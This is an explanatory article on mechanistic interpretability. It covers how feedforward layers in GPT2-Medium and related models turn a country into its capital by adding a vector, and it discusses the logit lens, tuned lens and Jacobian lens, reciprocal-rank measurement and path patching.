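# How feedforward layers in language models turn a country into its capital by adding a vector

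## How a transformer builds its next word, and what is claimed

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers train a transformer by adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody enters facts by hand, yet a trained model will often answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland, and it is not obvious from the parameters how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover such procedures by examining the network's internals.

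In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued that a model produces the name of a capital city when one component, late in the network, adds a vector to its running prediction. The addition makes the prediction favour "Warsaw" instead of "Poland", and the same vector can turn "China" into "Beijing". Their most detailed evidence comes from GPT2-Medium, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 24 layers and about 355 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

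### Tokens, the residual stream and the score of a word

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT2-Medium, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output.

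Each of the 24 layers makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which forms weighted averages of information from the current position and earlier ones. The second comes from the feedforward layer (many papers call it the MLP or FFN), which transforms the vector at each position separately. With $x$ for the residual stream at one position and $N$ for a normalisation step, a layer computes

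$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(N(x), \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{FF}(N(x'))$$

Normalisation subtracts the mean of the 1,024 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. This keeps the input to each part in a steady range without changing the stream itself.

The model predicts the next word at the last position of the prompt, a few tokens after "Poland". A feedforward layer at that position has no access to earlier words, so attention must carry information about Poland to that position before any feedforward layer there can turn it into Warsaw.

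After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and compares it with the whole vocabulary. Every token $w$ has an unembedding vector $u_w$. The inner product of the two vectors (multiply entry by entry, then sum) is the token's score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_w = u_w \cdot N(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

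The final stream is the sum of one starting vector, 24 attention outputs and 24 feedforward outputs, so each token's score is nearly a sum of their separate contributions. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) wrote this out for a single feedforward output $o$ in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If $E$ is the matrix of all unembedding vectors, then $E(x + o) = Ex + Eo$, so adding $o$ shifts the score of each token $w$ by $u_w \cdot o$. They left normalisation out of the derivation but confirmed by experiment that their findings hold with it included. The last normalisation divides all scores by a common factor that depends on the stream, so the shifts add up only approximately.

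From this one can read off what an added vector has to do. "Warsaw" overtakes "Poland" when

$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}) \cdot o > (u_{\text{Poland}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot x$$

that is, when $o$ favours Warsaw over Poland by more than $x$ favours Poland over Warsaw.

Merullo and colleagues usually put a worked example before the question. For instance, the prompt asks for the capital of France, gives the answer "Paris", and then asks for the capital of Poland. Researchers call this one-shot in-context learning, because the prompt contains one example and the model's parameters don't change. The example shows both the relation and the expected format. For the Poland question alone, GPT2-Medium's top prediction was "The", perhaps the start of a full sentence. Adding the French example changed the top prediction to "Warsaw".

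### The feedforward layer as a weighted sum of stored vectors

The claim concerns the second of the two additions, and its formula is short:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the normalised stream, and the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed vectors. The matrix $W_1$ turns the stream's 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the function $f$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_2$ turns the result back into 1,024 numbers. In GPT-2, $f$ is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Without $f$, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix.

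The same formula has a second form. Call the $i$-th row of $W_1$ a key, $k_i$, and the $i$-th column of $W_2$ a value, $v_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} f(k_i \cdot x + b_{1,i})\, v_i + b_2$$

Each feedforward layer in GPT2-Medium has its own 4,096 stored vectors, for a total of 98,304 across the model. A layer's output is always a mixture of its stored vectors, and the input determines only the amount of each. The layer would give nearly the same output for Poland and for China if it mixed them in nearly the same amounts for both.

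The inventors of the transformer had already pointed out that a feedforward layer can be treated as a memory with keys and values, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) recounts. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what a trained model stores in these layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 training passages that gave each key its highest coefficients, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Passages for keys in the lower layers often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while those for keys in the upper layers more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

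The values were harder to interpret. Geva, Schuster and their co-authors multiplied each value by the output matrix to find the token it scored highest, then compared that token with the word that came next in the training passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the upper layers the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases, which is a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. So the picture in which one key responds to "the capital of Poland" and its value supplies "Warsaw" describes at best a small part of what such a layer does.

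In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues studied a 12-layer GPT-2 and asked annotators to look for concepts in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled value. The annotators could tie 37% of these tokens to a concept, against 16% for random vectors. One value's highest-scoring tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". For whole outputs of a feedforward layer, the share was only 11.8%, excluding function words and punctuation, and the team judged these outputs uninterpretable when projected onto the vocabulary.

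Merullo and colleagues nevertheless returned to the feedforward layer's complete output. They saved this output, called an update vector here, from one prompt and studied how adding it to the stream changes the prediction, rather than which tokens it favours on its own. Researchers also still use the finer decomposition. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum and compares the stored vectors with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split a model's vectors into readable parts.

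### The older pattern: word2vec analogies

The title of the Merullo paper refers to a finding from 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained much simpler networks, with no attention and no non-linear hidden layer, to predict words from their neighbours. The methods and the software became known as word2vec. Their product was one fixed vector per word, and these vectors supported a kind of arithmetic:

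$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy} \approx \text{Rome}$$

To answer such a question, Mikolov's team computed the left-hand side and searched for the word whose vector was closest to it by angle, excluding the words in the question. The difference Paris − France then works as an offset for "capital of" that one can add to other countries.

The method worked often, but far from always. The test set had 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capital cities, and 10,675 about grammar, such as past tenses. The best model in the paper got 65.6% of them exactly right. Mikolov and colleagues estimated that the examples displayed in their paper would score only about 60% by the same strict measure. For instance, the analogy from Japan and sushi gave "tapas" for France. Averaging the offset over ten word pairs, instead of taking it from one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.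 The method works much better for some relations than for others.

Transformers have kept some of this geometry. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes a language model's token embeddings as a huge lookup table with a lot of word2vec-like structure. The structure also exists deeper in the network, in a messier form. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau fed countries and capitals to Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, each after the words "She travelled to", and ran the 2013 procedure on the vectors inside the model. The best accuracy with the raw vectors was around 50%. When they first multiplied the vectors by a matrix built from attention heads that copy word meanings, the arithmetic matched the model's own accuracy on a prompt with five worked examples. They speculate that an offset such as Athens − Greece, taken in this part of the space,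 may be the same vector that Merullo's team found in GPT2-Medium.

In 2013 the researchers did the addition themselves, on finished vectors, whereas the claim about GPT2-Medium is that the network does it during an ordinary prediction. The researchers also removed the starting country from the list of candidate answers. The network has no such step, so the addition has to make "Warsaw" score higher than "Poland".

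### The claim and its wording

Merullo and colleagues found the effect while studying a set of puzzles called Reasoning about Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The worked example capitalised its answer, "Silver", so the model had to find "brown" in the list and then produce "Brown". In a footnote, they describe most of their results as incidental findings from that project. They then narrowed the puzzle to its last step, capitalising the colour, and added two tasks: naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, and giving the past tenses of 1,567 verbs.

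Their claim has four parts, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. All four use the same terms: a relation such as "capital of" takes an argument (Poland) and yields an answer (Warsaw).

First, the argument, here the country, becomes the top-ranked word before the answer does. Applying the model's final output step to the stream at intermediate layers shows that GPT2-Medium favours "Poland" for several layers and then switches abruptly to "Warsaw".

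A feedforward layer makes the switch from country to capital. In the Poland example, this happens in layer 19, counting from 0. The stream's top prediction is still "Poland" after that layer's attention output is added, and becomes "Warsaw" once the feedforward output $o_{19}$ is added too.

The third part, that $o_{19}$ depends little on the argument or the surrounding text, is the most interesting. Merullo's team saved the vector from the Poland prompt and inserted it while the model was processing a meaningless string of words that led it to predict "China". The top prediction became "Beijing".

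Finally, they report that the model uses this mechanism in recall tasks, where the answer must come from training. The mechanism plays no visible role in copying tasks, where the answer is already in the prompt.

In slides from a talk, Pavlick (2024) set out two alternatives that the third part is meant to separate. A model might rely on word associations, so that "Warsaw" becomes likely simply because "capital", "of" and "Poland" are all present. Or it might infer from the example a function that maps France to Paris, and apply it to Poland. A vector that works for only one country would fit the first account, but one that works for many countries, in texts that never mention capitals, is hard to explain by association with the prompt.

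Adding the same vector $o$ changes the score of "Beijing" by one fixed amount and the score of "Warsaw" by another, whatever the country, so $o$ alone cannot make the model choose "Beijing" for China and "Warsaw" for Poland. On this account, $o$ contributes "capital of", and the information specific to each country must come from the residual stream it is added to or from later layers.

The wording of the claim changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of the first version, posted on 25 May 2023, described an important part of the mechanism as a "simple linear update" that the feedforward networks apply. Merullo and colleagues changed this to a "simple additive update typically applied by" those networks in the version published in June 2024 at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. "Additive" is more exact, since "linear"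 can also mean multiplying the input by a matrix, and the body of the first version already described the updates as additive. "Typically" means that feedforward layers are not always responsible. The 2023 version was also qualified, describing the mechanism as "partially responsible" for the recall of facts. Later summaries tend to omit such qualifications. For example, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) cites the result as showing that adding "Poland" or "China" to a single capital-city vector produces the correct capital.

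The evidence for the four parts also comes from different ranges of models. Merullo and colleagues examined the sequence of argument and answer, and the contrast between recall and copying, in models ranging from 124 million parameters to the 176 billion of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. They studied the reusable vector mainly in GPT2-Medium, because they had to work out by hand which layers to change and how.

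## Reading the prediction at every layer

To see whether "Poland" comes before "Warsaw", we have to read the residual stream before the end of the network. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a way to do this in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named it the logit lens. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the intermediate vectors have the same number of dimensions as the final one, so we can put them through the same output step, a method called early decoding.

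Write $r_j$ for everything that layer $j$ adds, attention and feedforward outputs together, and $x_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. The model's actual scores are

$$s_w = u_w \cdot N\Big(x_\ell + \sum_{j>\ell} r_j\Big)$$

and early decoding drops the sum:

$$s_w^{(\ell)} = u_w \cdot N(x_\ell)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, so the reading is the token the model would output if those layers added nothing. The method requires no training.

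Merullo and colleagues applied early decoding to the last position of each prompt. After every layer, they ranked the vocabulary by score and recorded the ranks of the argument and answer tokens. They took the reciprocal of each rank, so a token ranked first gets a 1. They then averaged these values over the prompts that the model answered correctly and plotted the two averages against depth. The crossover is the layer where the answer's curve passes the argument's.

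For simplicity, the prediction was read once per layer, after the feedforward output, so the reading can't separate what attention changed in that layer from what the feedforward layer changed. Finer readings are easy to take. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, decodes the residual stream before attention and again before the feedforward layer to find where the correct count gets suppressed.

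### Three tasks and their prompts

Each prompt contains one worked example and then the item to be solved.

| Task | Items | End of the prompt | Argument | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 248 countries and territories | Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | Poland | Warsaw |
| Coloured objects | 200 puzzles | What color is the sheet of paper? A: | brown | Brown |
| Past tense | 1,567 verbs | Today I abolish. Yesterday I | abolish | abolished |

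The coloured-objects prompt lists five things on a table: a brown sheet of paper and four others that are red, blue, teal and gold. The worked example asks about a silver keychain. The paper studies the step that capitalises the answer. The puzzles and the verbs come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models.

In GPT-2's vocabulary, "Warsaw" with a space in front is a different token from "Warsaw" without one. The expected answers begin with a space, so anyone who repeats the measurement but tracks the token without the space will get a wrong curve.

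The model predicts only one token at a time, so the method shows only the first token of an answer. GPT-2 splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", and "Pur" also begins many other words, so a high rank for "Pur" is weaker evidence than a high rank for "Brown". The same applies to any capital whose name takes several tokens, because the method counts it as found once its first token ranks highest.

This is also why Merullo and colleagues dropped verbs whose present and past forms start with the same token. If the program splits a past tense into the present form plus "ed", the argument and the answer have the same first token. Their curves then coincide, and a model that merely repeats the verb appears to have formed the past tense. The filter probably leaves a larger share of verbs whose past tense has its own token.

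### Three traces from GPT2-Medium

The first version of the paper gives layer-by-layer readings for three prompts. In the early layers, the top tokens are "(", "A", "No" and "The", which are unrelated to the question. The table starts at layer 14, counting from 0.

| Layer | Capital of Poland, with example | Colour, with example | Capital of Poland, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | None | The |
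| 15 | Poland | None | The |
| 16 | Poland | None | The |
| 17 | Poland | white | The |
| 18 | Poland | white | Poland |
| 19 | Warsaw | Brown | Poland |
| 20–22 | Warsaw | Brown | Poland |
| 23 | Warsaw | Brown | The |

Only the capital prompt with an example shows the full pattern, with "Poland" as the top prediction for four layers and "Warsaw" for the last five. When Merullo and colleagues replaced France and Paris in that example with Somalia and Mogadishu, the readings from layer 14 onwards stayed the same.

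The colour trace fits the pattern of argument first, then answer, less well. If it belongs to the puzzle about the sheet of paper, the argument is "brown", but the top token before "Brown" is "white", a colour that appears in neither half of that prompt. The stream may carry "some colour, in lower case" at that point, with the particular colour still undecided. "brown" may well have ranked second or third, which a list of top tokens can't show. Still, the argument never reaches the top in this example, so the pattern is at best a tendency.

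Without a worked example, "Poland" becomes the top prediction at layer 18, three layers later than with one, and "Warsaw" never does. In the last layer, the prediction returns to "The". So the country can become the top prediction even when the model isn't about to name the capital.

### The crossover in six models

Merullo and colleagues plotted the curves for all three tasks in six models: four sizes of GPT-2 (from 124 million parameters and 12 layers to 1.5 billion and 48 layers), GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), and BLOOM (176 billion parameters, 70 layers). In most of these 18 combinations, the curves form an X as the argument rises, the answer overtakes it, and the argument falls. They report that the curves cross at a similar relative depth across models, about two-thirds of the way through, and that the pattern becomes more prominent in larger models.

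They divide the process into three stages. In argument formation, the argument rises to become the top token. In function application, the top token switches abruptly from the argument to the answer, usually when a feedforward layer adds its output. In saturation, the answer stays on top, and the remaining layers supposedly don't change the prediction. The term "saturation" comes from Geva's group, who used saturation events to save time by stopping the computation early.

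The curves cross in an X partly because of how the data were selected. They include only items that the model got right, so the answer's reciprocal rank must be 1 at the last layer. If the argument ranks above the answer at any earlier layer, the two curves have to cross. How high the argument climbs, and at which layers, is more informative than the crossing itself. The selection also shrinks the sample. GPT2-Medium got 41% of the capitalised colour puzzles right, so its curves for that task include only about 80 of the 200 items.

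Merullo and colleagues also give a mundane explanation for the sharper pattern in larger models. A deeper model provides more readings, so the argument stage is less likely to begin and end within a single layer, between two readings. The larger models in this set mostly have more layers, except GPT-J, which has four times the parameters of the largest GPT-2 but far fewer layers.

### What an average of reciprocal ranks hides

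Suppose the answer ranks 1st, 10th and 100th on three prompts. The mean reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100}\right) = 0.37$$

Converting this average back into a rank gives $1/0.37 \approx 2.7$, or "about third", but the answer wasn't third on any of the three prompts. The mean rank is 37 and the median is 10. The top few places dominate the average. A move from 2nd to 1st adds 0.5 to an item's score, while a move from 5,000th to 50th, which may reflect far more processing inside the network, adds less than 0.02. Merullo and colleagues describe some later averages as "the 3rd-highest ranked word", which can mislead in the same way.

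The same arithmetic may make the crossover look steeper than the underlying change in the stream. On a prompt where the argument ranks first and the answer second, their scores could approach each other gradually over ten layers without changing the curves. When the answer's score passes the argument's, the answer's curve jumps from 0.5 to 1 and the argument's drops from 1 to 0.5.

Ranks also favor common words. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a blog post by a self-described beginner, tested several decoding methods on GPT-2 small. One seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers when scored by the rank of the correct next token, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Similarly, if a country's name is more common in text than its capital's, the country may start with an advantage unrelated to the question.

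One good reason to doubt that such effects explain the whole crossover is that it disappeared when Merullo and colleagues put the answer in the prompt for the model to copy, even though the country's name was still there. A standing preference for country names would have survived that change.

### Probabilities in the last layers

A token can stay ranked first while its probability falls from 60% to 20%, as long as no other token exceeds 20%. A plot of ranks therefore can't show whether the last layers leave the answer's probability unchanged. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) repeats the readings with probabilities instead of ranks. Its prompts combine each of 15 countries with each of 15 phrasings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", and include no worked example.

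Lv and colleagues confirmed the order of events. In GPT-2 small, the country became visible at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. In GPT-2 medium, the crossover came at layer 15. In GPT-2 large, the capital narrowly overtook the country at layer 22, but the two stayed close until the country's probability dropped sharply at layer 27. Lv and colleagues count the later layer as the switch. Measured in completed layers, the switches come 92%, 67% and 78% of the way through the small, medium and large models. The Poland trace above switches at 83% in GPT-2 medium, where Lv's average is 67%. "About two-thirds" is a loose summary, and the crossover layer depends on the prompts and the measure as well as the model.

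The predictions at each layer also depend on the prompt's wording. When Lv and colleagues changed the phrasing to "X's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 of GPT-2 small fell from as much as 50% to about 5%. The top token there became "located" on almost every prompt, so someone who looked only at top tokens would have missed the argument stage. The capital still overtook the country at layer 10, and adding a worked example removed the difference between the phrasings.

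The larger disagreement is about saturation, the final stage in which the prediction has settled. In GPT-2 small, the probabilities of both the country and the capital fell steeply in the last two layers. They fell less when the prompt contained one or two worked examples. Lv and colleagues conclude that the earlier paper found a settled final stage only because it measured ranks.

The researchers traced the decline of the correct answer in the last layer to two sources. Most attention heads there (the separate units that make up an attention layer) attend mainly to the first token of the text and copy very common tokens from it, such as "and", "a" and the full stop. The feedforward layer then pushes the stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text. To test this, they blocked the heads from attending to earlier positions and subtracted from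 the stream a constant vector estimated for the feedforward layer. Blocking the heads raised the average probability of the correct capital in GPT-2 small from 5.53% to 15.51%, and the subtraction raised it further to 25.93%.

Their explanation is that training penalizes a confident wrong answer heavily, so a model does better to end on a less confident distribution. This is plausible, but they call the part about the average token anecdotal, because they could check it only in the GPT-2 family, where word frequencies from a suitable corpus were available. The suppression itself also appeared in OPT-1.3B (2022) and partly in Llama-2-7B (2023). In Llama, the last feedforward layer still suppressed the correct answer, but the last attention layer boosted it. The chat version of Llama gave the correct capital a final probability of 76.60%, compared with 29.11% for the base version.

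The last layer can thus substantially change a prediction that looks finished. The zero-shot trace fits this, since layer 23 replaced "Poland" with one of the most common tokens in English. This weakens the claim about capitals only slightly, because the order of country and capital stays the same under the changed measure, but it contradicts the idea that the model stops changing the prediction once the answer ranks first.

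### Where early decoding fails, and what replaced it

All these readings assume that the output step can use a vector from the middle of the network. Training doesn't enforce this. If the average sum of the later layers' additions is far from zero, leaving it out distorts every reading by the same amount. The directions that represent a given word may also change from layer to layer.

Belrose and colleagues measured both problems. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, they averaged the early-decoded probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averaged final ones. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So early decoding of GPT-Neo puts far too much weight on some words and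 too little on others, whatever the text.

Belrose's team found that the plain method works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for BLOOM and a small OPT model, where in more than half the layers the top token was often the input token. In the capitals prompt, the last input token is the colon after "A", so this fault alone wouldn't push "Poland" to the top. But it does make the BLOOM curves, which extend the finding from a few billion parameters to 176 billion, the least reliable of the six. The team tested models of up to 20 billion parameters, so how badly the fault affects the largest BLOOM is unknown.

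Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction before the output step:

$$s_w^{(\ell)} = u_w \cdot N(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the stream from one layer's coordinates to those of the last. A short training run fits both for each layer to make the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The result was less biased and predicted text better in every model family tested.

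That training target is a drawback for studying how the model gets from Poland to Warsaw. Fitting a lens to reproduce the final output favors showing "Warsaw" as soon as it can be guessed from anything in the stream, even if the model itself reaches Warsaw only by way of Poland. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such lenses "skip to the answer" in early layers and miss the concepts in between. If the tuned lens showed no crossover, that would be only weak evidence against an argument stage.

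Their own method, developed at Anthropic, is the Jacobian lens. It also multiplies the stream by a matrix before decoding, but nobody fits that matrix to the answer. Its entries measure how much a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final stream, at the same position $t$ or any later one $t'$, averaged over about a thousand ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad s_w^{(\ell)} = u_w \cdot N(J_\ell\, x_\ell)$$

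On Claude Sonnet 4.5, this lens found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens or the tuned lens, even when averaged over only ten texts. It reads single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "ext", and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

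For GPT-2, however, the plain logit lens beat the Jacobian lens in the beginner's test mentioned above, at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT2-Medium. The main score measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, which isn't quite what the Jacobian lens is for. But the Jacobian lens also lost at predicting words up to five places further on, which is close to its stated purpose. The test used at most 150 texts for the average. Together with Belrose's verdict on GPT-2, the result suggests that the oldest and simplest lens was a fair choice for the model that supplies most of the evidence. The BLOOM curves most need redoing with a newer method.

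A lens can't show whether the model uses the information the lens displays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the logit lens correlational for this reason, and *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information that later layers rely on may never appear among the top tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, without drawing causal conclusions. If "Poland" is the top token at layer 18, the next layer could be using it to produce "Warsaw". "Poland" could also be a by-product that the next layer ignores, while the information about the country that the model does use sits in a part of the stream that the output step doesn't register. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the stream and seeing what happens to the answer.

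## Finding the layer that turns the argument into the answer

To find out which of a layer's two additions turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", we decode the stream as it enters the layer, again between the two additions, and once more after both. With $a$ for the attention output and $o$ for the feedforward output,

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a, \qquad x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + o$$

If "Poland" ranks first at $x_{\text{mid}}$ and "Warsaw" ranks first at $x_{\text{post}}$, the feedforward output caused the switch, because nothing else changed in between. Merullo and colleagues base their claim about layer 19 of GPT2-Medium on this reasoning. They don't count how many other prompts behave the same way.

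Lv and colleagues took the same three readings in GPT-2 small, on their 225 prompts without worked examples. In layer 10, the capital was still less probable than the country after the attention output, but more probable after the feedforward output. The 225 prompts contain only 15 different facts, and most of the countries are large and often written about.

The layer where the capital overtakes the country need not be the one that closed most of the gap between them. Suppose the capital trails the country by 9 points, and five feedforward layers in a row each shift the gap by 2 in the capital's favor. The gap goes from 9 to 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the fifth layer puts the capital ahead by 1. Someone who looked only at the top token after each layer would credit the fifth layer with the whole switch, although it did no more than each of the other four. GPT-2 large may be a case of this kind,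 since the capital narrowly overtakes the country at layer 22 but the country's probability falls sharply only at layer 27. Merullo's team also suspects several similar updates in a row in GPT2-Medium, because a transplant into any single late layer raised the answer without bringing it to the top. A careful report would therefore give how much every sublayer changes the gap, $(u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{argument}}) \cdot N(x)$, as well as where the gap changes sign.

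### Path patching

Decoding shows where the prediction changes, but it can't show which earlier parts the change depends on. For that, researchers replace a component's output and watch the answer. The difficulty is that a replaced output also alters everything computed from it later. In a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output is

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

and $f_0$ appears twice, once on its own and once inside $f_1$. An ordinary transplant from another input $x'$ changes both. Path patching changes only the route under study, for instance the direct one:

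$$y' = x + f_0(x') + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that path patching can distinguish a component's direct effect on another from its effect through a third, while an ordinary transplant cannot.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". They wanted to know which attention heads affect the output without going through other heads. Their version therefore lets a head's altered output pass through later feedforward layers but not through other heads. This restriction is useful because they also found backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail, which can hide the importance of the usual ones. The version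 also suits the study of capitals, because a head that writes only "Poland" at the last position can raise the score of "Warsaw" if a later feedforward layer converts one into the other, and the method counts that as part of the head's effect.

Lv and colleagues adopted this algorithm. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over all the prompts, which blurs the identity of the country, and measured the change in the capital's score relative to the vocabulary's mean score:

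$$\Delta = \left(\frac{\hat{\pi}}{\pi} - 1\right) \times 100\%, \qquad \pi = s_{\text{answer}} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} s_v$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\hat{\pi}$ is the value after the replacement. The two heads that supported the correct answer most were head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0). Both run before feedforward layer 10.

At the last position, both heads attend mainly to the country's name. The more they attend to it, the further their output extends along the country's unembedding vector, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. So these heads appear to carry the argument from its place in the prompt to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They are still the important heads when the prompt is "X's capital is" instead of "the capital of X is".

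L10H0 is a general copying head. Wang and colleagues had already identified it as one of three heads that copy the remaining name in sentences about Mary and John. When they simulated each of these heads attending to a name, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that suppress the names they attend to, L10H7 and L11H10, and Lv's team found the same two suppressing the country. L9H8 is more specialised. It was active for countries but not when the model had to name a product's developer, such as Apple for the iPhone.

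L9H8 also does some of the conversion. A head has a fixed matrix that determines what it writes when it attends to a given position. Lv's team multiplied the stream at the country's position by that matrix, decoded the result and found correct capitals among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used only the country's raw embedding, before any layer had processed it. They don't say for how many of the 15 countries this worked. The capital still ranked below the country after layer 9, so the head doesn't complete the switch, but GPT-2 small stores the pairing of countries and capitals in more places than feedforward layer 10.

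This experiment replaces each output with its average over countries, which, as Wang and colleagues explain, removes what varies across the prompts and preserves what is constant. If a feedforward layer added the same vector for every country, the replacement would change nothing, and path patching would give the layer a score of zero even if the model never ranked a capital first without it. Merullo's team describes this kind of output. So the experiment can find the parts that carry "Poland" but will miss a part that supplies a constant "capital of". To find that part, the replacement has to come from prompts that ask for something else, such as the currency of Poland.

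The experiment also doesn't show how much of the heads' effect on the final stream passes through feedforward layer 10. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, blocks the last position's attention to the question's subject and compares the scores that a feedforward output gives to the answers with and without that attention. The same test on the capitals prompt would show how much of layer 10's push towards "Warsaw" depends on the last position attending to "Poland".

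Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths and stressed that it only locates a behaviour on a chosen dataset, without explaining what the located parts compute. They also proposed a score for how much of the model's behaviour survives when the input is replaced on every path except those included in the hypothesis. Even a standard explanation of how small attention-only models continue repeated text, in which two heads cooperate, scored only 28.2%, and 48.6% after a refinement. Lv's team reports no such score for its account of capitals, so we don't know how much of the prediction its two heads and feedforward layer explain together.

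### An output that decodes to neither word

When Lv and colleagues decoded the output of feedforward layer 10 on its own, both the capital, Warsaw, and the country had a probability of zero. The output had a cosine of 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular.) Someone who looked only at this output would miss the layer's role in turning the country into the capital.

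An example with invented scores shows why that conclusion would be wrong. Before the addition, "Poland" scores 100, "Warsaw" 99, and every other token at most 90. The feedforward output adds 1 to "Poland", 3 to "Warsaw" and 8 to a few unrelated tokens. Decoded alone, the output favours the unrelated tokens and gives the other two almost no probability. Added to the stream, it raises "Warsaw" to 102 and "Poland" to 101, while the unrelated tokens reach at most 98. "Warsaw" overtakes "Poland" because the output adds more to it, which a list of the output's top tokens doesn't show. This may also partly explain why Geva's annotators found so little in the whole outputs of feedforward layers.

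The published averages don't fully explain the reversal, however. The output has a cosine of 0.048 with the country and 0.034 with the capital, so it raises the capital's score more than the country's only if the capital's unembedding vector is at least 1.41 times as long. Before the addition, the stream had cosines of 0.213 with the country and 0.197 with the capital, and the country was still ahead, so the ratio of lengths must be below 1.08. If the scores are plain inner products, a typical pair of words can't meet both conditions. The final normalisation could explain the mismatch, since it rescales every entry of the stream before the comparison. Large differences between countries, which averages would hide, could also explain it. Either way, the most useful number to report is $(u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{argument}}) \cdot o$, computed for each country separately with the normalisation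 included.

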